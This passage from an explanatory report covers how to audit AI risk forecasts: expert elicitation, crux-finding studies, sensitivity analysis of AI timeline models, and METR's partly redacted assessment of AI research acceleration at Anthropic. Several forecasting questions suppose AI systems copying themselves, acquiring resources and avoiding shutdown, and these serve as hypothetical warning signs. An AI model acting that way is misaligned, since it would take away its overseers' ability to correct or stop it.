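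If the organisers publish the answers, a reviewer can recalculate the weights, or remove one expert and see how the result changes. But the reviewer can't tell from the scores why an expert believes something.

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a dispute over whether Cooke's method of weighting experts works, which was still going 25 years after he introduced it. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly reward skill at describing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about the subject can outscore an overconfident specialist. They see no reason to expect that skill to carry over to the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why it wouldn't carry over.

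Seed questions for AI catastrophe are hard to write because they should resemble the real question, and there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. In their 2022 proposal for scoring such forecasts, Karger and colleagues call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". Questions about next year's AI can be scored, but they would give both sides of the extinction debate similar weights, because people in the persuasion tournament who disagreed enormously about extinction were about equally accurate in the short run.

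Rae and Alexander list three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of causes, and general skill at extrapolating from the past. They think all three are weakest where there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well. Both conditions seem to apply to AI catastrophe. Cooke's method would be easier to use for inputs such as the price of chips or the size of ransoms, because new figures for these come out every year.

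### Questions that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started from hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters.

An interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it happened. They usually repeated these steps for two later dates, producing a series of increasingly strong warning signs.

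The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions precise enough to settle. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will shut many people out of ordinary life in some country, for example through asset freezes that affect 1% of the population for over a year or by excluding 5% of voting-age citizens from a national election. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each question on a shorter list.

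To compare the questions, the researchers calculated how much uncertainty each answer would be expected to remove. For a probability p, the usual measure of uncertainty is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. The value of a question is then

H(current forecast) − [P(yes) × H(forecast if yes) + P(no) × H(forecast if no)]

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. Her forecast if it doesn't follows from these figures, because the two must average out to 20%:

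(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%

Her uncertainty is now 0.500. After she learns the answer, it will be either 0.593 or 0.434. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.490. On average, then, the question removes about 2% of her uncertainty, even though it concerns an alarming event that she thinks is fairly likely.

The same arithmetic can expose inconsistent answers. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, but thinks an event with a 20% chance would raise it to 10%, has implied a risk of at least 2%. McCaslin and colleagues detected answers like this in their survey and asked people to revise them.

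Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This probably overstates the method's advantage, because the same eight superforecasters had helped choose the shortlist, a benefit the popular questions didn't have. The result also depends heavily on one superforecaster, who gave the question about shutting people out of ordinary life a 0.5% chance of a yes, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the answer were yes. By the formula, the question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty. Without that answer, the question's average value falls from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and by a rough calculation the ninefold advantage becomes sixfold.

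The conditional answers can still show a reviewer assumptions that an overall forecast hides. When asked to suppose that there is no safely aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070, the experts became more worried on average and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters pictured a world with no artificial general intelligence at all.

Thinking through combinations of events may also change people's forecasts. Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk under each of the 16 combinations of four possible warning signs, and two of them roughly quadrupled their overall estimates, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. But several months had passed since the main survey, so news about AI may have caused the increases instead.

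The method takes a lot of work. The interviewers asked how much each event would change a forecast but forgot to ask how likely the interviewee thought the event was, and the value of a question depends on both.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each of their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and many of the concerned participants were AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants.

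The sceptics read a long case for taking AI risk seriously and could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% by the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously that spring.

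Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the two sides simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Scholars in other fields have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

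The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptical participant they call Blake and a concerned one they call Yael.

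| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake puts the chance that evaluators will find these abilities at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%, which the researchers combine into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either measure, almost all of the disagreement would remain even with the best crux. The crux helps mainly because Yael would worry less if nobody had found the abilities by 2030. If evaluators did find them, the gap in percentage points would grow.

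The next few years could still matter to the dispute. The organisers tested each crux separately, and several surprises together might move people much further. A sceptic's low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The median sceptic would make that tenfold increase if METR found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

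Two people can also interpret the same event differently. If a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a laboratory result that only technically counts. Their forecasts would then be conditional on different events. Wording mattered in other ways too. Both groups thought it important whether AIs with different goals would all tend to seek power and resources, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median member of either group.

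The failed cruxes were informative too. The concerned group would learn a lot if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. Most of the sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts at all, so learning the answer would be expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%. The most valuable question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Part of the dispute is therefore about whose judgment to trust, which neither group's original probability showed.

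Longer-term questions located the disagreement better than near-term ones. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. But very bad outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, so some of the agreement may come from the broad definition. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

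Outsiders can check much of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* includes the organisers' code and each participant's conditional forecasts, published under an alias. A reviewer can use these to recalculate the value of every crux, or to find the pairs of participants who would disagree more once the METR question was resolved.

### Borrowing someone else's model

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster can take someone else's breakdown of a problem and fill in their own numbers instead of inventing cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute had already done this when it ran Cotra's model with forecasts from the persuasion tournament.

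The biggest difference was over spending. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. The tournament's forecasters, answering in 2022, put even the high end of their range at about $70 million and expected the cost to take more than six years to double after that. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million, already more than the forecasters expected any run to cost by 2024. Replacing Cotra's answers with theirs moves the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090.

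This is a good reason to ask experts about inputs. The spending forecasts began to fail within months, and the model shows how much the error matters.

However, the tournament had no question about how much computation transformative AI would require, which strongly affects Cotra's result. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the comparison, objected that changing only that requirement to match his own view gives a median of about 2030. The forecasts of prices, spending and algorithmic progress matter a great deal to someone who accepts Cotra's requirement, but much less to someone who thinks developers already have nearly enough computation. So the comparison can't show what date the forecasters' full set of beliefs would imply.

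The input for algorithmic progress was also a poor match for Cotra's model. The tournament asked how efficiently AI would learn to classify images by 2024 and 2030, so someone had to extrapolate the answers to transformative AI and the year 2100. Anyone auditing an input like this needs to see the question the experts answered as well as the number that went into the model.

### Fine questions or coarse ones?

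The ransomware study asked experts about ten separate quantities. An online commenter questioned whether this was better than describing an AI's abilities in detail and asking for the yearly risk. Jakub Krys, one of the modellers, replied that experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to think about.

Krys also worried that coarse questions would hide differences in interpretation. When asked about the total damage from AI-assisted ransomware, one expert might picture today's gangs with better tools and another might picture thousands of new criminals. Their answers could differ widely even if they agreed about both scenarios, or match for unrelated reasons. Narrow questions make it easier for everyone to judge the same scenario, so the remaining differences are more likely to be real disagreements. The answers also show which step contributes most to the risk. Even so,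 Krys said that experts often interpreted the narrow questions differently.

The commenter was more concerned about the links the model leaves out, such as the effect of profitable attacks on the number of attackers and on victims' defences. Experts can allow for these when they estimate total damage, but not when they judge a single step. Krys accepted this but noted that adding the links would mean asking experts for still more numbers. Krys also conceded that a coarse question might let a group of experts average over scenarios the modellers had missed, and said they hadn't tested this.

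There is some evidence that detailed questions produce better estimates than a single overall one. Krys pointed to a textbook that cites three studies with this result, from 1988 to 1996, but cautioned that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model.

The modellers hope to ask experts about both the separate steps and the total, then compare the answers, much as Good Judgment did for Carlsmith's six steps. If an expert's answers about the steps multiply to $200 million a year, but the same expert estimates the total at $500 million, the organiser can ask what accounts for the difference.

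Splitting up a question can leave each piece too vague to check. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 AI risks separately, and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations take no further precautions. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Presumably many overlap, so the same disaster could count under several headings. The definition of catastrophe was also broad. It covered over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms, so two experts who both gave 15% might have had quite different disasters in mind.

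### How strong is the evidence for each practice?

The best-supported practice is to question several experts and combine their answers with a simple rule. Rae and Alexander conclude that this makes estimates more accurate, and they found no evidence that more complicated processing works better. For an audit, though, organisers also need to publish the individual answers, because an average of 10% could come from ten people who all say 10%, or from nine who say 0% and one who says 100%.

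Good evidence supports testing the wording of a question before relying on the answers. In AI Impacts' survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 69 years. Asking for conditional forecasts has been tested less widely, but it exposed inconsistencies and different readings of the same event in both of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies. The evidence that interviews produce better cruxes comes from only eight superforecasters. Nobody can check before 2030 whether people will change their minds as they predicted, and the organisers hope to follow up then.

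Other practices rest mostly on argument. No one has shown that Cooke's weights improve forecasts of AI catastrophe, and using coarse questions to correct fine ones is still only a plan. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces you can't see, your "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star, but its "plausibility" is 4/6, because up to four faces could have one. If Ana gave a belief of 2% and a plausibility of 60% instead of just 10%, a reviewer would learn that she is mostly expressing ignorance. That seems useful, but forecasters would need to show that they can give both numbers consistently.

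To test these methods directly, researchers could plant the same mistake in the records from a Delphi round, a set of conditional forecasts and a plain survey, give the records to different reviewers, and count how many reviewers found it. The ransomware modellers' trial with planted errors came closest to this, but it involved only one reviewer and one kind of record.

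## How can a reviewer find the assumption that drives a result?

The reviewer in the planted-error trial had to judge each number by eye, and thought two of the false ones were only a little high. With a working copy of a model, a reviewer can change a number and see how much the answer moves. Varying the inputs takes the least work, so it makes sense to do that before changing the model itself.

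### One input at a time

The one-line formula used earlier to summarise Cotra's model has two inputs. It divides the gap in effective compute by the yearly growth in effective compute. Suppose a forecaster puts the gap at 12 orders of magnitude, give or take 3, and growth at 0.8 orders a year, give or take 0.2. The central answer is 15 years. If growth stays at 0.8, a gap of 9 gives 11.25 years and a gap of 15 gives 18.75. If the gap stays at 12, growth of 1.0 gives 12 years and growth of 0.6 gives 20. The two inputs seem to matter about equally, and the answer seems to lie between 11 and 20 years.

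That range is too narrow, because the forecaster could be wrong about both inputs at once. A gap of 15 with growth of 0.6 takes 25 years to close, and a gap of 9 with growth of 1.0 takes 9 years. In the slow case, the two changes cause delays of 3.75 and 5 years separately, but together they cause a delay of 10 years, which is 1.25 years more than their sum. The extra 1.25 years is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both inputs change.

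A reviewer who changes one assumption at a time can miss an important one if its effect depends on another. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, speeding up algorithmic progress or lifting the cap on it hardly moves the date on its own, but doing both makes the date more than five years earlier.

Varying one input at a time misses more as a model gains inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, calculate that with ten inputs, this method leaves over 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. The method is adequate if the model is linear, but only 7% of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed clearly used a linear model. Even so, 42% of the sensitivity analyses they could classify varied one input at a time. Modellers like the method because it's easy to interpret and seldom crashes the program. Some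 may also not want to see how wide the range of their forecast becomes when all the inputs vary at once.

### All the inputs at once

Variance-based analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed, varies every input together and divides up the variance of the results (the square of their standard deviation). An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value:

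S = 1 − (average variance left after learning this input) ÷ (total variance)

Its total index also counts its interactions. It is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned everything else:

T = (average variance left after learning all the other inputs) ÷ (total variance)

As a shortcut for small models, a reviewer can multiply each input's uncertainty by how much the answer changes per unit of that input. Each extra order of magnitude in the gap adds 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 years, so an uncertainty of 3 orders contributes a standard deviation of 3.75 years. Near the central values, the answer changes by 12 ÷ 0.8² = 18.75 years for each unit of growth, so an uncertainty of 0.2 also contributes 3.75 years. If the two inputs are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(3.75² + 3.75²) = 5.3 years, and each input accounts for half the variance.

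The shortcut treats the formula as a straight line, so it misses interactions. For an exact calculation, suppose the gap is equally likely to be 9 or 15 and growth is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0. The four possible answers, in years, are:

| | Growth 0.6 | Growth 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 9 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Gap 15 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 12 | 16 |

The total variance is 33, and learning the value of either input reduces it to 17 on average. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 1 − 17/33, or 48%, and a total index of 17/33, or 52%. The two first-order indices sum to 32/33, and the remaining 1/33, or 3%, comes from the interaction, which both total indices include.

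The interaction is much larger in a recent model of AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. In the model, this happens only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and the compute needed to run it falls quickly enough. Tadepalli drew six inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli notes that this figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

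The rate at which AI becomes more efficient has a first-order index of 45%. The index is 11% for growth in research staff and at most 2% for each of the other four inputs. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency would remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs, so the total index for efficiency is 76%. These interactions are large because the other inputs can affect whether there is an explosion only if efficiency improves fast enough. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% among the fastest fifth.

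Growth in time horizons has a first-order index that rounds to 0.00, but that alone doesn't justify ignoring it. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that an input is unimportant only if its total index is close to zero, because an input that has no effect on its own may still matter in combination with others.

Computing both indices for every input takes N × (p + 2) runs of the model, where N is the size of the basic random sample and p is the number of inputs, according to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026). Kwa counted 33 inputs in the AI Futures Project's model, so a sample of 1,000 would require 35,000 runs. A small model can complete them in seconds. The runs also tend to expose bugs, because they include combinations of input values that the modeller never tried.

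### What the modeller held still

Now suppose the forecaster enters growth as exactly 0.8. The standard deviation of the answer falls from 5.3 years to 3.75, the index for growth falls to zero, and the gap appears to cause all the uncertainty. The forecast looks more precise although the forecaster has learned nothing, and reviewers using the analysis would examine the wrong input. Narrowing a range has a similar but smaller effect. Entering growth as 0.8 ± 0.1 reduces its share of the variance from a half to a fifth.

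Sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs the modeller varied, over the ranges the modeller chose. A reviewer should list every number in the code, mark the ones that never change, and compare the ranges of the others with their sources.

Tadepalli's paper gives enough detail for this. It combines four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient into a central value of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. One of the four is only 1.09-fold, far below that range. It may be reasonable to discount this estimate because it excludes gains that depend on the size of the training run. But the choice matters because at that rate the efficiency condition would fail by a factor of almost ten.

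The range for time-horizon growth also omits the slower 2019–2025 trend, in which horizons doubled every 196 days. It covers only the trend since 2023, in which they doubled every 131 days. At the slower rate, with the other inputs at their central values, the measure of whether AI takes over tasks fast enough for an explosion falls from 3.45 to about 2.3. That is still above the threshold of 1, so this omission is probably less serious.

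Some factors have no input in the model. Tadepalli warns that it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, potentially one of the biggest bottlenecks. It also counts AI that chooses experiments better than the best humans do only as a gain in efficiency. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how much an omission like this can matter. It adds the benefit of choosing experiments better to a model in which more capable AI helps research only by getting more work out of the chips it runs on. Under the paper's assumptions, algorithmic progress then sustains itself for almost any split of spending between experiments and AI researchers, as long as the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21.

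An older case shows that a plausible range can still be wrong. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes the safety model for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, which had 286 sub-models. The modellers assumed that water would seep through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the repository, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, when including cracks would have been more realistic, and no analysis within their range could have revealed this error.

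### Changing the model itself

To test a structural assumption, a reviewer can replace it and leave everything else alone. Kokotajlo did this in December 2025 with the curve for time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project, changing it from superexponential to exponential delayed his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the exponential curve gave 2030. However, replacing one part of a model can make the old value of another part inappropriate. Kokotajlo noticed that his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs depends on how he interprets time horizons, and that a different curve implies a different interpretation.

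A second test is to compare the model with history, which exposed the error in the AI 2027 speedup equation. A bad match is more informative than a good one, because a complex model can be adjusted until it fits. Saltelli and colleagues quote a warning from 1981 that complex models, "with judicious fiddling, can be made to produce virtually any desired behaviour". A reviewer can guard against this by fitting the model only to data up to, say, 2023 and checking its predictions for 2024 and 2025. If the predictions are wrong, the mistake could be in the data, the equations or the whole conception of the model, so it helps to check intermediate results, such as past spending or algorithmic progress, as well as the final date.

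A reviewer can test a model with absurd inputs for which the right answer is obvious. In the two-input model, a gap of zero should give zero years, and it does. Negative growth should mean that AI never arrives, but growth of −0.8 gives −15 years, a date in the past. Negative growth could also turn up in an ordinary forecast. If growth follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about six in 200,000 draws will be negative. A draw of 0.01 gives 1,200 years, and a few such draws can distort the average. Epoch AI recommends a gentler test for GATE, its model of AI and the economy. Users change the inputs slightly and check whether the results change a lot, which may mean that the program failed to solve its equations properly.

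Reviewers also have to compare the code with the text, as titotal did when he found that the AI 2027 simulation never used its published curve fit. Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris*, cite an estimate that commercial software has between 1 and 25 errors per 1,000 lines. Suppose a model has 10 errors per 1,000 lines, half of the code runs, and one error in ten changes the results without anyone noticing. A program of 20,000 lines would then contain about ten such errors. At the same rates, a program of 300 lines, roughly the length of the AI 2027 model, would contain 0.15 on average, but that model had at least one.

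The last test of structure is to compare rival models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithms improve only as fast as computing power for experiments allows. In their model, if growth in computing power halves, growth in time horizons halves too. The assumption, which they say is contestable, rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments and produces an explosion in about half of its draws. Comparing the two models shows that a great deal depends on whether AI research can speed up without more computing power for experiments. A reviewer could not learn this by varying the inputs of either model.

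In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, climate research groups run their own models on the same scenarios and publish the results in a common format. Two AI forecasters could similarly agree on a milestone, then each run their own model with the other's inputs. If the dates converge, the disagreement was about inputs; otherwise it was about structure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, want influential AI forecasting models to face scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling, from institutions independent of the companies whose future the models predict.

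Agreement between models would still need careful interpretation. Tadepalli uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how much of the growth in time horizons comes from software, so even these two very different models share an input.

### Where did the number come from?

None of these tests shows whether an input deserves to be believed. Saltelli and colleagues' 2012 paper proposes a broader procedure called sensitivity auditing, for models that people use to justify policy. It has seven rules:

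1. Check whether someone is using the model to impress or confuse people.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that the model's users have forgotten.
3. Check whether anyone has understated the uncertainty of the inputs to keep the result from looking useless.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the model transparent enough for outsiders to reproduce the results.
6. Make sure the model answers the right question.
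7. Analyse the answer that matters for the decision, varying all the assumptions together.

Dutch researchers applied the second rule to an official estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. They found 35 assumptions, many of which the report had not stated. Experts, including some from the institute that made the estimate, ranked them by influence. They ranked first the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the government had asked the institute to take for granted. The most influential assumptions also tended to have the weakest support, and the most troublesome ones had entered the calculation through figures borrowed from other fields.

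To grade that support, the auditors used a scheme called NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz published in 1990. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The assessment is an expert's view of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree describes how someone produced it, with scores on a five-point scale for questions such as how directly the evidence measures the quantity and whether anyone has checked the result independently. A reviewer might grade two inputs from AI models like this, with 4 as the best score:

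| | Yearly gain in AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | Time horizon an Automated Coder needs (Kokotajlo) |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral and unit | 2.5-fold per year | 1 year of skilled work |
| Spread | 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold | Perhaps 1 month to 100 years |
| Assessment | Noisy; sources differ about tenfold | Could easily be wrong by a factor of ten |
| Pedigree: directness | 2: mainly prices of open models answering science questions | 1: test tasks, which are tidier than real work |
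| Pedigree: evidence | 2: few models over a short period | 0: a guess |
| Pedigree: method | 2: a pooled average of four estimates | 1: informed judgment |
| Pedigree: independent check | 2: compared with training data, where one source is far lower | 0: none so far |

These scores are illustrative, and another reviewer might reasonably change several of them. Combined with a sensitivity analysis, they help a reviewer find the inputs that deserve the most scrutiny, which are those with a weak pedigree and a strong effect on the result. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have stood out if the sensitivity analysis had also lifted the cap.

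Auditing can also be abused. Tobacco companies exaggerated uncertainty to cast doubt on the harm from smoking, and critics accused the US government of demanding extra analysis to slow regulation. An auditor should therefore question a range that seems too wide as well as one that seems too narrow.

### Can a model be too detailed to audit?

Puy and Saltelli argue that adding detail often makes a model less certain and harder to check. A model with k inputs has 2ᵏ − k − 1 possible interactions among them. Kwa's eight-parameter model has 247, while the AI Futures Project's has about 8.6 billion. Most won't noticeably affect the result, but a reviewer can't know in advance which ones will.

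Detail can also hide a questionable assumption. After the 2015 Paris climate agreement, modellers added modules to their models of climate and the economy so that the models could meet the 1.5 °C target. These modules assumed that the world would remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technology that was still at an early stage of development. Puy and Saltelli cite a critic who thinks such models now contain too many assumptions for peer reviewers to handle.

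This is a strong objection to detail for its own sake, but a simple model can hide assumptions by leaving things out. Tadepalli's model has only six inputs, and a reader can recalculate its central results by hand, but it leaves out experiments. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) accepts that complexity brings data-entry mistakes, bugs and results that are hard to interpret, but also that a model needs some complexity to be realistic.

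Modelers can reduce the problem by publishing a small version beside a large model. If the two disagree, a reviewer can add the missing parts to the small one, one by one, until the difference appears. A reviewer can also treat related inputs as a group, much as Tadepalli did when calculating the 24% for five inputs together. Sorting 33 inputs into five groups cuts the number of runs from 35,000 to 7,000, and the reviewer then needs to examine individual inputs only in the groups that matter.

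### What authors need to publish

These tests depend on what the modeller discloses. A forecast with a graph and a few central values allows almost none of them.

| What to publish | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The code | Reproduce the result and compare the program with the text |
| The data | Fit other curves and hold back recent years as a test |
| Inputs that anyone can edit | Vary them together and try absurd values |
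| The source of each input, and the effort behind it | Grade its pedigree and question its range |
| A dated log of changes | Separate new evidence from corrected mistakes |
| Whether the author chose the inputs before seeing the result | Judge whether the author steered the model towards an expected answer |

Some AI forecasters already do much of this. Tadepalli published code for every figure and table. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs to Davidson's model and includes a sensitivity analysis, though it calls that analysis "superficial". The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasters' inputs, so Jaffe and Sherburn could run 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's parameter distributions of 16 August 2026. The date lets later readers identify which version they tested.

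Authors disclose the effort behind each input less consistently. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values are grounded in data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". That is honest, but a reviewer needs each input labeled as one or the other. Someone who spent two weeks on one number and two minutes on another should say so, because the second is probably easier to improve.

The last item in the table is the hardest to verify. Forecasters can say that they didn't look at the results while choosing their inputs, but readers have to take their word for it. Forecasters can remedy this by publicly posting their inputs, with a date, before running the model. They can still revise the inputs afterwards, as long as they keep both versions available and give a reason for each change. Readers will then be able to see whether every revision moves the predicted date towards what the forecaster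 already believed.

Publishing a sensitivity analysis is not enough if the conclusions ignore it. *How is model-related uncertainty quantified and reported in different disciplines?* (2022) found that papers often reported uncertainty but based their conclusions largely on single best estimates. It proposes a separate section on uncertainty in every modelling paper. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and government agencies could require proof of an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and details of a model's purpose, funding and excluded variables. Without such a requirement, a modeller who honestly varies everything may look less certain than one who varies very little.

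Adjustments to a model's output need the same treatment. In December 2025 Lifland published both his model's median for the Automated Coder, which was late 2030, and his all-things-considered median, which was mid-2032. He attributed the difference mainly to unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, and listed the other adjustments he had considered. A reader who thinks data will be plentiful can see which adjustment to dispute. Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the range, and said one of his considerations was "some private info" pointing to an earlier date.

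## What happens when the decisive evidence is withheld?

Kokotajlo's "private info" was one of several considerations, and readers could ignore it and still follow the rest of his reasoning. A harder case came in November 2026, when METR concluded that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic far more than many forecasters had expected, but couldn't publish most of its reasons. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027 and named METR's work as the biggest single cause.

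### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

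METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released. It also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

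That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At the low end, the choice of assumption therefore affects the estimate more than noise in the scores does. Including other developers' models cut the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

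Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought that other factors unrelated to AI assistance had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

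### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists three kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

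Of METR's two main conclusions, the redactions damage the 80% figure much more than the overall judgment of about 2. That judgment is close to the published benchmark result of 1.9, and its range of 1.3 to 3 resembles the range METR got by changing its analysis, so a reader could reach a similar estimate without the redacted evidence. The 80% figure has no such published support. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup are redacted. Cotra now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

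Evidence can also be missing because a check was never completed. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but the company dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers therefore can't ask to see the result, as they could with a redacted paragraph.

### From a guess to a forecast

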